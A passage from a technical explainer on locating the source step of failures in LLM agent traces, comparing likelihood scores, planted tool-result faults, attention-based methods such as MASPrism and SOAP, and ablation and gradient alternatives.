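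Liu and colleagues conclude that NLL tends to find symptoms rather than sources. Low hit rates on Who&When fit that explanation, because the benchmark labels only sources. If NLL ranked step 4 first in the example run, that would count as a miss even though NLL had found the error message. But the hit rates would also be low if NLL selected steps unrelated to the failure. Neither benchmark labels symptom steps, so these tests can't distinguish the two explanations.

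There is some evidence that the most surprising step tends not to be the source of the failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that it was the decisive step in only 3.70% of algorithm-generated logs and 8.05% of hand-crafted ones. Picking a step at random would be right in at least 10% of the algorithm-generated logs.

### An experiment with planted faults

A researcher who plants a fault knows where it is and can compare the faulty copy's score with the intact copy's. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, using tool results from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Its retail part has 114 tasks in which an agent uses 16 tools to look up and change customers' orders.

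Xu and colleagues scored each tool result twice. The first score, S₀, is its mean NLL when the model has only the tool's schema, the formal description of the tool and its data. The second, S₁, is the mean NLL when the model also has everything earlier in the run, including the shop's policy, the customer's messages and previous tool results. They then took the difference:

G = S₁ − S₀

Earlier text usually makes a result easier to predict, so G is normally negative. An order record might score 1.2 from the schema alone and 0.4 with the full context, which gives G = −0.8. If a false value in the record contradicts the context, S₁ rises and G moves closer to zero. Names and numbers are difficult to predict, which makes plain NLL hard to compare between steps, and the subtraction removes much of that difficulty.

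They planted three kinds of fault in the result of a tool that looks up an order:

- **Failed call:** an error message from the benchmark's own software replaced the record.
- **Falsified status:** the record gave the order a different status, such as the tool might legitimately return. The schema allows seven values, and the status determines what the shop's policy lets the agent do.
- **Falsified identifier:** the record named a payment method with a correctly formed identifier that didn't belong to the customer.

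The fault always appeared in the first such lookup at or after the second tool call. Xu and colleagues replayed each task's reference sequence of actions instead of letting an agent choose, so that everything before the fault stayed identical. They kept a task only if it replayed without error, it had a suitable lookup with at least one later action, and the true record didn't already conflict with what the customer believed. This left 53 tasks. There are fewer pairs for the other two faults because some records lacked the field to be falsified. They used Qwen3-8B for all the scoring.

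The table shows how often each fault raised the scores compared with the intact result of the same task. The last column is about the model's most likely next action and covers only tasks where that action wasn't already almost certain.

| Planted fault | Pairs | S₀ rose | G rose | Most likely next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 | 53 | 45 | 15 of 22 |
| Falsified status | 46 | 25 | 26 | 6 of 20 |
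| Falsified identifier | 37 | 18 | 30 | 0 of 16 |

The failed call raised S₀ in all 53 pairs. An error message is unlike the order record that the schema describes, so it is surprising even without the rest of the run. Error messages are also much shorter than records, but scoring only the first token gave the same separation, so length doesn't explain the result. This is direct evidence that NLL responds to one kind of symptom, a visible tool failure.

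The falsified identifier had no consistent effect on S₀, which rose in 18 of 37 pairs. One would expect this of a value that is valid in form. G rose in 30 of the 31 pairs where the correct identifier had appeared word for word earlier in the run. It rose in none of the other six, where the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details.

Falsifying the status produced no clear pattern, and G rose in 26 of 46 pairs. Customers usually described an order's status in their own words, and detecting the contradiction often required applying the shop's policy. G therefore responds much less reliably to a conflict that takes reasoning to find than to a conflict with text already in the trace.

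#### Scores after the fault

Xu and colleagues also scored the tool results that followed. These were identical in every version, so any difference came from the changed context. After a failed call, G was higher for the next result in all 51 tasks that had one, with a median increase of 0.085 per token. The median increase shrank to 0.028 and then 0.008 over the following two calls.

The two falsified values had no such effect on later steps. For the next tool result, G rose in 22 of 45 pairs with a false status and 18 of 37 with a false identifier. This is evidence against the idea that a hidden mistake will make later steps surprising. However, a real agent might act on the false value and cause new errors. The replay prevented this by fixing every action and keeping all later tool results true, so it tested only the effect of the false text itself.

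#### What the next-action probabilities added

At each point, the model could call one of the 16 tools or reply to the customer. Xu and colleagues calculated a probability for each of these 17 actions from the model's probabilities for starting a tool call and for each tool name. They used actions instead of individual tokens because token uncertainty is often high in free-form reasoning and very low in fixed formatting, whatever the agent is about to do.

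The uncertainty measure was entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the probability of action j. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and about 2.83 when all 17 are equally likely. With intact results the median was 0.005, so the model was usually almost sure of its next action. A falsified status produced the largest increases, including one of 1.20. But entropy alone is a poor indicator of trouble, because failed calls often reduced it by making the model more certain that it should retry the lookup.

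Looking at which actions became likely was more informative. After a failed call, the probability of using one of the two tools that re-read the current data rose in 34 of 53 tasks and fell in two. Over the whole replay, failed calls changed the most likely action 28 times. In 16 of those cases, the new most likely action was to read data again, and in 14 of the 16 it repeated the failed lookup.

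The falsified status changed the most likely action 15 times, never to one that checked the data. In nine of those cases, the new action would have altered the shop's records, and eight of the nine used the same tool. NLL was thus least reliable at detecting the fault that led the model towards changing an order on false information. By contrast, the falsified identifier was usually visible in G but never changed the most likely action.

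When reading a finished trace, it could help to score the name of the tool the agent called next separately from the rest of the step. The name takes only a few tokens, so an average over the whole step would largely hide how surprising it was. A separate score would preserve part of the information in the action probabilities. A low probability for the chosen tool would not necessarily indicate a mistake, because a sudden change of plan can be a sensible response to new evidence.

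#### Applying the result to a failed trace

Faults are easier to detect with NLL in this experiment than in ordinary debugging because Xu and colleagues compared each faulty result with an intact copy, so the scores of the unchanged tokens largely cancelled out. Suppose a record has 300 tokens and a false identifier adds 20 to their total NLL. The mean NLL per token rises by less than 0.07, which is easy to see beside an intact copy but could be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between steps without one.

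A developer with only the failed trace can still calculate G by running the model once with the schema and once with the full context. G was negative in all 53 intact results, so a value near or above zero might be a useful warning. Xu and colleagues did not test such a cut-off on unpaired results. Their study also covers only one model, one type of customer service and one point in each run.

In the example run, step 4 resembles a failed call and should be easy to detect. Step 5 contradicts the year in step 2, so its NLL may rise as it did for the false identifiers in the experiment. Step 2 is misleading but contradicts nothing before it. Xu and colleagues predict, but did not test, that such a result would not show up in either the likelihood scores or the action probabilities.

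## Measuring which earlier steps a step attends to

Attention can help trace a visible symptom, such as the error message in step 4 of the example run, back to a mistake that looked ordinary, such as the wrong year in step 2. After identifying likely symptom steps, Liu and colleagues measure which earlier steps the reader model attended to while processing them, and treat those with the most attention as candidate sources.

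### From token weights to a score for two steps

The calculation starts from the weights that each attention head produces after softmax.

1. Average the weights over all heads and the chosen layers, which leaves one weight for each pair of tokens.
2. For each token of the later step, add up its weights on all tokens of the earlier step.
3. Average these sums over the tokens of the later step.

For a later step i and an earlier step j, this gives

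A(i→j) = (1 / |Tᵢ|) Σₜ Σᵤ αₜᵤ

where t runs over the tokens of step i, u over the tokens of step j, and αₜᵤ is the averaged weight. Suppose the later step has two tokens and the earlier one has three. The first token puts weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 on them, and the second puts 0.10, 0 and 0.20. The sums are 0.10 and 0.30, so the score is 0.20. On average, a token of the later step places a fifth of its attention somewhere in the earlier step. The rest goes to other steps, to any instruction in front of the trace, and to the later step itself.

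Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues aggregate in the same way and then divide each score by the total for all the earlier steps they keep. Scores of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15 become 0.50, 0.125 and 0.375. The division doesn't change the ranking for a single symptom. But when a method adds up scores from several symptoms without it, a symptom whose tokens mostly attend to their own step has little influence on the result.

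The choice of layers is unsettled. MASPrism uses the last 20%, or five or six of the 28 layers in Qwen3-0.6B, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got their best results on Qwen3.5-9B from the earliest quarter. Some newer models also have fewer usable layers. Qwen3.5 alternates ordinary attention with linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state and so has no softmax weight for each earlier token. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use only the ordinary attention layers.

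### Long steps collect more weight

Summing attention over an earlier step's tokens favours long steps. If a model spread its attention evenly over the text, a 300-token step would score ten times as high as a 30-token step. In the example run, suppose step 4 places a total weight of 0.10 on step 2, a note of five tokens, and 0.30 on step 3, a script of 60 tokens. Step 3 has three times the total weight, but step 2 ranks higher per token, with 0.02 against 0.005.

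Dividing by the length of the earlier step removes this bias. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for images, averaging the weights over both the generated text and the image region. But a mean can understate the attention to a long tool result in which only one number matters. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues prefer the sum because it keeps the total attention to a step. A developer could compute both and look at the steps they rank differently.

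MASPrism's first pass gives every step the same token limit, so summing and averaging attention over a step's tokens produce the same ranking, except where a step is shorter than the limit. The second pass uses the same formula, but it restores the full text of the suspected symptoms and sources and cuts all other steps to brief openings. The suspected steps are then among the longest in the input and can receive more attention weight for that reason alone. A high rank in the second pass therefore doesn't independently confirm a high rank in the first.

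### What storing the weights costs

Each head produces one attention weight for every pair of tokens. Qwen3-0.6B has 16 query heads per layer, which share eight sets of keys but produce separate attention weights. Storing these weights for one layer in 16-bit precision takes 16 × 2 = 32 bytes per pair.

| Input length in tokens | One layer | Six layers | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.0 GB | 12 GB | 57 GB |
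| 32,000 | 33 GB | 197 GB | 918 GB |
| 287,000 (average raw GAIA trace) | 2.6 TB | 16 TB | 74 TB |

Almost half of these numbers are zeros, because a token can't attend to later ones, but a simple implementation stores them anyway. Liu and colleagues used an RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory, which helps explain why their program failed on many raw traces.

Ordinary inference doesn't store the full attention matrix. Fast attention kernels (small programs that run on the GPU), such as FlashAttention, compute it one tile at a time. For each tile, the kernel multiplies queries by keys, uses the resulting scores to mix the values, and then discards the scores. It keeps only a running maximum and sum of the scores for each token, which are enough to apply softmax correctly across tiles. The hidden states match those computed from the full matrix, apart from rounding, but the kernel has no attention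 weights to return. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a developer who wants the weights has to select the slower "eager" implementation, which builds the whole matrix.

#### Computing only the rows for symptom steps

Measuring what a symptom step attends to requires only the attention weights of its own tokens, which are rows of the matrix. The steps with a high NLL can't be identified until the pass is over, but a program can store the queries and keys of the chosen layers and compute the rows afterwards. For 8,000 tokens, the queries and keys of one Qwen3-0.6B layer take about 49 MB, and the rows for a 200-token symptom step take another 51 MB. The program has to save the queries and keys after the model encodes token positions in them, or the weights will be wrong.

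Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also use only the rows of the step they are scoring. They run the model separately for each step, on the trace up to that point. As with NLL, a single pass over the whole trace would give the same result if the trace fits within their token limit. For longer traces, separate passes preserve the most recent context for each step.

#### Reducing each layer as the model produces it

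A program that needs scores for every pair of steps can process each layer in blocks of rows and keep only the step totals. Let W be one head's weight matrix and E a table with a row for each token and a column for each step, containing a 1 where the token belongs to the step. Then

S = D⁻¹ Eᵀ W E

contains all the step-to-step scores for that head, where D is a diagonal matrix of step lengths. At 8,000 tokens, a block of 512 rows takes about 131 MB for all 16 heads. A 50-step trace leaves 2,500 scores per head, or about 2.2 MB for all 448 heads in the model. This is small enough to keep the heads separate and decide later how to combine them.

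A fast kernel can calculate W E without storing W. It normally outputs W multiplied by the values, so a developer can run it a second time with E in place of the values. The output then gives each token's total weight on every step. Kernels commonly require the values to be as long as the queries, which have 128 numbers in this model, so one run covers up to 128 steps. The longest hand-crafted log in Who&When has 130 steps and would need two runs.

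### First tokens, recent text and differences between heads

Softmax weights must add to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models often put much of it on the first tokens of the input, which Xiao, Tian and colleagues called "attention sinks" in 2023. An experiment by Oh and colleagues shows that this weight can have little to do with content. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in which generated text could not attend to the prompt in the top eight of 32 layers, and the average benchmark score fell from 51.4 to 49.1. When they made only the marker at the start of the input visible again, the score recovered to 51.2. That marker can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the task.

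If the input begins directly with step 1, that step receives the sink's weight and may look like the source of every symptom. This mistake could even improve results on the Who&When benchmark, because the labelled source tends to come early. On average, it is about the fourth step of nine in the algorithm-generated logs and about the sixteenth of 52 in the hand-crafted ones. MASPrism puts an instruction before the trace, so the first token isn't part of any step. Other special tokens can cause a similar problem. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes them when scaling its gradient-based scores, because they often receive disproportionately large values.

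Attention also tends to favour nearby text, partly because some heads mostly track the last few tokens. The step just before a symptom can therefore score highly whether or not it contributed to the failure. A developer could correct for this by comparing each step's score with the usual score at that distance, measured over many traces. If the previous step usually receives 0.12 and a step three places back usually receives 0.04, a score of 0.12 for the previous step is ordinary, but 0.06 for the earlier one is 50% above normal. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe such a correction.

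Heads also differ in what they attend to. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows this with a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. While the model Phi-3.5-mini wrote its answer, one head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances it mentioned, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Two heads in other layers concentrated on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads can hide the useful one. Suppose one of 96 heads puts half its weight on the source step while the other 95 put 0.01 there. The average is 0.015, close to the 0.01 that an irrelevant step might receive.

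Attention also varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Oh and colleagues found that generated tokens attended strongly to the prompt in the middle layers and much less in the upper ones. They also used the entropy of the attention weights over the prompt tokens to measure how selective this attention was. On reasoning and knowledge tasks, total attention to the prompt peaked in layer 1, but it was most concentrated around layers 13 and 14. A high total can therefore come from small weights on many tokens. Step-to-step attention has the same problem, since a score of 0.05 could come from one important number or from 300 tokens with tiny weights.

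### Do symptoms attend more to the source?

Liu and colleagues tested whether symptom steps in Who&When attend more to the annotated source than to other steps. For each symptom, they subtracted the attention on a comparison step from the attention on the source. The comparison step was either a neighbour of the source or a randomly chosen earlier step.

| Logs | Comparison step | Pairs | Source received more attention | Median difference | p-value |
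|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | Neighbour | 191 | 68.6% | 0.0019 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hand-crafted | Random earlier step | 189 | 64.0% | 0.0018 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Algorithm-generated | Neighbour | 141 | 60.3% | 0.0057 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Algorithm-generated | Random earlier step | 86 | 55.8% | 0.0020 | 0.0498 |

The p-values come from one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences by size, ignoring sign, and check whether the positive ones hold more of the high ranks than expected by chance. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not. The 191 pairs come from at most 58 logs, so each log contributes more than three on average, and all pairs from one log share the same source step. If that step receives more attention for some unrelated reason, the differences for all its pairs will tend to have the same sign.

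The result for the hand-crafted logs probably still holds despite this problem, but the evidence for it is much weaker. If each of the 58 logs counted once and the percentages stayed the same, a sign test, which counts wins but ignores their size, would give p-values of about 0.003 for neighbours and 0.02 for random earlier steps.

The evidence in the last row of the table is weak even if the pairs are independent. The source scored higher in 48 of 86 comparisons, for which a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.17. The Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0498 is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold and would fail a correction for running four tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that in short logs a random earlier step is likely to be close to the source, which makes the two harder to tell apart. I doubt this, because neighbours are even closer to the source, yet the source scored higher than them more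 often. A random earlier step may instead score high because it is sometimes the opening plan, which many later steps refer to.

Step length could also explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues sum the weights over all tokens of a step and report no adjustment for length, so a source longer than its neighbours would tend to score higher even if the symptom had no special connection to it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that always choosing the shortest step did worse than choosing at random, so labelled sources are seldom the shortest steps.

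A win rate of 64% against random earlier steps is also a modest basis for a ranking. If a symptom has 20 earlier steps besides the source, about seven of them will on average receive more attention than the source, which puts the source around eighth. Combining several symptoms may improve the ranking if their errors differ, but not if they all attend to the same wrong step.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

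Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain the output, words with high weights should matter to it, and changing the weights should change it. They tested both predictions on models with an attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions.

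"Attention Is Not Explanation" removed one word at a time and measured how far the output moved, to see which words mattered. It then compared this ranking of words with their ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. The paper also searched for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model put high weight on "waste", but moving that weight to "was" gave the same prediction.

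Much of the mismatch seems to arise before the attention layer, because a BiLSTM's vector for one word already contains information from the words around it. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.08–0.47 to 0.48–0.84. The same concern applies to transformers, which mix information between tokens at every layer. By the upper layers, the hidden state of "1973" in step 3 can include information from step 2. If step 4 attends to step 3, the attention weight shows that the model read from step 3, but the information may have come from step 2.

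Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for individual texts while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained models end to end to find alternative attention patterns. They found such patterns, but these did poorly in a separate diagnostic model. They concluded that the earlier results don't rule out attention as a useful explanation. They also proposed checking whether learned attention does better than uniform weights, which is equally useful for agent traces.

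*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) later objected that researchers who want to know which input tokens mattered have little reason to use attention, because saliency methods such as gradients and token removal were designed for that purpose. For failure attribution, the best reason to use attention is that the reader model computes the weights anyway, while gradients need a backward pass and considerably more memory, and removing steps needs a new forward pass each time. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicts that the dispute will continue for some time.

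### Tests against ablation and gradients

Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned the question into a prediction problem. They define the influence of a piece of text by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how much less likely the model's output becomes. Simple averages of attention predicted these effects well for some models and badly for others. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient:

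score(s) = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

Here aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l places on source s, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. As in MASPrism, this attention is summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the output's tokens. The coefficients θ are learned by removing random groups of sources from training examples and fitting the scores to the measured effects. After that, scoring a new example needs no ablations.

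To evaluate the scores, they remove the highest-scoring sources and measure how much the log-probability of the output drops. They also remove random groups of sources and check whether the predicted effects rank the groups in the same order as the actual effects. The learned scores performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for each example, while using a fraction of the compute. Deleting the low-scoring parts of a context also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

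MASPrism's average is the special case of this formula in which all heads in the last layers have the same coefficient and all other heads have a coefficient of zero. A developer could learn the 448 coefficients for Qwen3-0.6B by removing steps from traces and measuring how the probability of the later steps changes. No one would need to label errors, and reading a new trace would take almost the same amount of computation as before. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* uses a similar approach for images, with 1,152 attention features for a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer. It uses training examples only from cases where the model answered correctly, but for failure attribution a developer would want to include failed runs, since attention may behave differently in them.

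Gradient-based methods have had mixed results on real failures. Tan and colleagues start from the first wrong token a model wrote and a correct alternative, and trace the difference between their logits back to the input. They collected 300 Qwen3-4B failures on the agent benchmark GAIA2, with an average input of 12,374 tokens. Only 17% had a wrong token and an alternative that met their criteria, one of which was that the alternative put the model back on a correct path. The attribution scores showed a recognisable pattern in most of those cases, but a substantial share of cases on mathematics problems remained unexplained.

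Most commonly, the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of its input. In one case from another benchmark, a user asked for an itinerary without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma, and its scores showed no influence from the instruction against it, while the same instruction clearly counted against the comma in Qwen3-4B. Attention-based tracing can miss this kind of error, because if the reader model also gives the instruction too little weight, the symptom step will have no strong link to it.

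Tan and colleagues also found that masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was usually enough to make the model drop the wrong token. This is stronger evidence of influence than an attention weight, but the method requires a correct alternative, which a developer with only a failed trace often doesn't have.

### What routing needs and what a causal claim needs

Liu and colleagues describe attention as evidence for routing and ranking and make no formal causal claim. The standard for routing is fairly low. Attention weights can explain the model's reasoning poorly, as long as they put the true source on a shortlist more often than a rule that needs less compute would with a list of the same length.

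Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues score each step from its hidden states, then pass part of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they attend to. To test whether the attention weights help, they compared them with uniform weights. On the algorithm-generated logs, the method identified the correct step 47.6% of the time with attention weights and 40.2% with uniform weights, a difference of fewer than five logs in a test set of 63. On CORRECT-ERROR, a benchmark of 2,226 traces, the figures were 61.8% and 60.8%.

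The advantage on the algorithm-generated logs also depended on passing scores back only to the most attended step. Accuracy fell to 41.8% when scores were passed to the two most attended steps and to 40.2% when they were passed to all of them, the same as with uniform weights. The comparison did not test always linking each step to the one just before it. Since attention favours recent text, that rule might reproduce part of the gain.

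A causal claim about the reader model requires an intervention, such as removing an earlier step and measuring whether the symptom becomes less likely. Removing one step can still miss the source. If a developer removes step 2 from the example run, the year 1973 still appears in step 3, so the error message in step 4 may be just as predictable. Removing both steps would show their joint effect but not which of them introduced the mistake. Activation patching is another option, and it copies hidden states between a run on a faulty input and a run on a corrected one. Tan and colleagues point out that suitable pairs of inputs are hard to construct for real failures.

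None of these interventions shows what caused the agent to fail, because they change only how the reader model processes a finished log. To test whether step 2 caused the failure, a developer has to correct that step, rerun the agent from step 3, and see whether it now succeeds. Agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so the developer needs several reruns with the correction and several without it. Attention can reduce the number of reruns by narrowing down which steps to test. At ten corrected reruns per step, testing five candidates would take 50 runs, compared with 500 for every step of a 50-step trace.

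## Ranking the likely sources of a failure

A ranking method has to identify which steps count as symptoms, combine the attention from several of them, and select what to leave out when a trace is too long to read in full. MASPrism does this with two prefill passes and simple arithmetic. SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh et al., October 2026) also uses attention but replaces NLL with a score calculated from hidden states.

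### The first pass: symptoms and candidates

MASPrism first cuts every step to the same number of tokens and marks the omissions. Cutting the whole trace at one end would lose either the early steps, where many mistakes start, or the late ones, where they become visible. Liu and colleagues assume that the opening of a step usually shows what the agent is doing. They also put a short instruction before the trace to explain that the omissions are deliberate.

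The reader model processes this shortened trace once. The program then calculates each step's mean NLL and the attention between steps, ranks the steps by NLL, and moves up those that contain words such as "error" or "exception". MASPrism takes the top 20% of steps as symptoms on Who&When and the top 50% on TRAIL, because TRAIL has several annotated errors per trace. A 50-step trace would have 10 symptoms at the first setting and 25 at the second, and a developer with a new trace has no annotations to guide the choice.

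Next, the program adds up the attention that each earlier step k receives from the symptoms:

Hₖ = Σₘ A(m→k)

The sum runs over all symptoms m that come after step k. The five steps with the highest totals become candidates for the source.

Liu and colleagues tried this idea in their preliminary test. They took the five steps with the highest NLL in each trace and ranked earlier steps by the attention they received from those five. Compared with ranking by NLL alone, this raised the top-5 hit rate from 53.60% to 96.40% on the algorithm-generated logs, where five random picks succeed about 60% of the time. The rate rose from 87.50% to 100% on the GAIA traces and from 26.67% to 64.70% on the hand-crafted logs.

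However, the two percentages for the hand-crafted logs can't come from the same set of logs. The NLL figure is only possible with 15, 30 or 45 logs, and 64.70% is only possible with 17, 34 or 51, so part of the improvement may come from which logs each test included.

### The second pass: the final score

For the second pass, MASPrism restores the full text of the symptoms and candidates and keeps only a short opening from every other step. Just before the earliest symptom, it inserts a note that the next step is anomalous and that the model should trace backward to the cause.

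The reader model never writes a reply, so the note can only affect how the model processes the text that follows. The note can't change the NLL of earlier steps, but it may change which of them the symptoms attend to. It could also lower the NLL of an error message, since the model has just read that something is wrong.

The program recalculates both signals and selects a new set of symptoms by the same rule. For each symptom m, it gives every earlier step k a score:

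s(k|m) = [A(m→k) / Āₘ] × [1 + max(0, Nₘ − Nₖ)]

Āₘ is the average attention from symptom m to all the steps before it, so the first factor is 1 for a step that receives an average amount. The second factor contains the NLL contrast. It is 2 if the symptom's mean NLL is 1 higher than the earlier step's, and 1 if the earlier step's mean NLL is equal or higher. Liu and colleagues included the contrast because a source may look ordinary while its consequences look abnormal.

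The final score adds up the results over all symptoms and multiplies the sum by a consensus factor:

Score(k) = [Σₘ s(k|m)] × (1 + λ|Vₖ|)

Vₖ is the set of symptoms that rank step k among their top five earlier steps, |Vₖ| is the number of symptoms in it, and λ is 0.3. One such symptom multiplies the sum by 1.3, and ten multiply it by 4. MASPrism outputs the steps in order of score, along with the symptoms that led to each one.

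### The example run, scored

Suppose the second pass over the example run about the bridge gives these values:

| Step | Mean NLL | Attention from step 4 | Attention from step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2. Wrong year | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3. Script | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4. Error message | 2.8 | – | 0.40 |
| 5. Final answer | 2.4 | – | – |

Steps 4 and 5 have the highest NLL and serve as the symptoms. MASPrism's 20% setting would select only one symptom from five steps, but this example needs two to show how the scores combine. For both symptoms, the average attention to earlier steps is 0.20.

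Step 2 receives 0.30 of the attention from step 4, which is 1.5 times the average. The NLL contrast is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, so the score is 1.5 × 2.8 = 4.20. Step 2 receives average attention from step 5, and the contrast is 1.4, so the score is 1.0 × 2.4 = 2.40. The two scores sum to 6.60. Step 2 is among the top five earlier steps for both symptoms, so the consensus factor is 1.6 and the final score is 10.56.

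| Step | Score from step 4 | Score from step 5 | Sum | Consensus factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 1.6 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 2.40 | 6.60 | 1.6 | **10.56** |
| 3 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 3.25 | 1.6 | 5.20 |
| 4 | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 2.60 |

Step 2, the true source, ranks first. Step 4 ranks last even though it receives the most attention from step 5. Only one symptom comes after step 4, and its NLL is higher than step 5's, so the NLL contrast term adds nothing to its score. Without that term, step 4 would rank second.

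This ranking depends heavily on the attention values. If we swapped the attention that steps 2 and 3 receive from each symptom, step 3 would outscore step 2 by 8.56 to 6.40. The NLL contrast is only about a quarter higher for step 2 than for step 3, too little to offset attention to the wrong step.

### Preferences built into the formula

Earlier steps tend to score higher whatever they contain, because more symptoms come after them. Suppose a 50-step trace has a symptom at every fifth step, from step 5 to step 50. If every step has the same NLL and each symptom attends equally to all the steps before it, then s(k|m) is always 1. The sum for a step is then the number of symptoms after it, which is ten for steps 1 to 4, five for step 27 and one for step 49.

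The consensus factor can widen this gap. When attention is equal, the program's tie-breaking rule determines the top five. If the rule puts earlier steps first, steps 1 to 4 are in the top five for all ten symptoms and score 10 × 4 = 40. Step 27 is never in the top five and keeps its score of 5. On a benchmark like Who&When, where the labelled source tends to come early, this preference for early steps can produce correct answers for reasons unrelated to the text.

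Dividing by average attention can have the opposite effect. If we ignore the NLL contrast, the scores from one symptom add up to the number of steps before it, so a symptom at step 50 contributes 49 points in total and one at step 5 contributes four. If 30% of the attention that the symptom at step 50 gives to earlier steps goes to step 49, then step 49 gets 14.7 points from it. That is more than the ten points step 1 gets from ten symptoms that each give it average attention. Late symptoms can thus dominate the ranking, and they may favour the steps just before them.

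The second pass also favours the steps whose text it restores, because longer steps collect more attention. MASPrism scores every earlier step, including those whose text it has cut, but a source the first pass did not select is unlikely to rank first. In a 50-step Who&When log, the first pass selects at most 15 steps.

Length matters among the restored steps too. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that always naming the longest step was right in 19.54% of this benchmark's hand-crafted test logs, compared with 5.08% for random guesses. Some of MASPrism's success on these logs could therefore come from long steps receiving more attention. Dividing each attention score by the length of the earlier step would test this.

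MASPrism only scores steps that come before a symptom, so it can't identify an error in the last step as the source of a failure. In a log of five steps, the 20% setting selects one symptom, and if that is step 2, only step 1 gets a score. In short logs, an early step could be selected fairly often because early steps have little context to make them predictable.

### Removing parts of MASPrism

Liu and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the method. The Who&When columns give the share of logs in which the top-ranked step was the labelled source. The TRAIL columns give location accuracy, the share of annotated error locations that the method recovered.

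| Version | Hand-crafted | Algorithm-generated | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.59% | 36.51% | 0.591 | 0.451 |
| No second pass | 5.17% | 33.33% | 0.511 | 0.381 |
| Second pass without restored text | 5.17% | 35.71% | 0.575 | 0.397 |
| One pass over the raw trace | 6.90% | 33.33% | 0.222 | 0.384 |

On the hand-crafted logs, the full MASPrism method finds 16 of 58 sources. Without the second pass it finds three, about as many as random guessing would. On the algorithm-generated logs, the four versions differ by at most four correct answers out of 126. One reason may be that five candidates and one or two symptoms cover most of a nine-step log, so MASPrism has little left to narrow down.

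The second pass helps on long logs only if it restores the text of the selected steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the detail missing from the shortened steps, but a single pass over the raw trace, which contains all the detail, found only four sources in the 47 hand-crafted logs that fit in memory. The benefit seems to come from restoring only some steps. This may help the model focus on relevant text, or it may simply give the selected steps an advantage because they are longer.

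The low score in the last row appears to come mostly from memory failures on 73 of the 117 GAIA traces. If those traces counted as zero and every trace had equal weight, the other 44 averaged 0.222 × 117 / 44 = 0.59, the same as the full method's score on all traces. Those 44 were probably shorter and easier than average, but the result doesn't clearly show that a single pass is less accurate when it runs. The first pass is still valuable because it lets MASPrism process the other 73 traces.

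The SWE-bench score in the same row is puzzling. The preliminary test excluded these traces as too long, yet a single pass over them scored 0.384, and Liu and colleagues mention no memory failures for this part of TRAIL.

The researchers didn't test the method without the keyword rule, the inserted note, the NLL contrast or the consensus factor. The most important missing test is the one without the keyword rule. A text search for "error" needs no language model, and if it finds most of the useful symptoms, NLL may contribute little. A developer could check this by selecting symptoms with keywords alone and leaving everything else unchanged.

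A later replication casts doubt on the benefit of the second pass. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran MASPrism and got 5.17% (3 correct answers) on the hand-crafted logs and 33.87% (42 correct answers) on 124 of the algorithm-generated ones. Liu and colleagues got the same numbers of correct answers without the second pass. The match may be a coincidence, but the replication did not show the large gain on long logs.

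### SOAP: a score from hidden states

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that the most surprising step is seldom the labelled source. Picking that step did worse than random guessing on the algorithm-generated logs, where random guessing was right 12.10% of the time, and slightly better on the hand-crafted logs. These results don't test MASPrism, which uses NLL to find symptoms. In the algorithm-generated logs, sources were the most surprising step less often than chance, which fits the idea behind the NLL contrast.

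SOAP compares each step with steps from other failed runs. The calculation works as follows.

1. Average the hidden states of a step's tokens at one layer of the reader model. This gives a vector v for the step.
2. Do the same for every step in a reference collection of failed traces, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix R.
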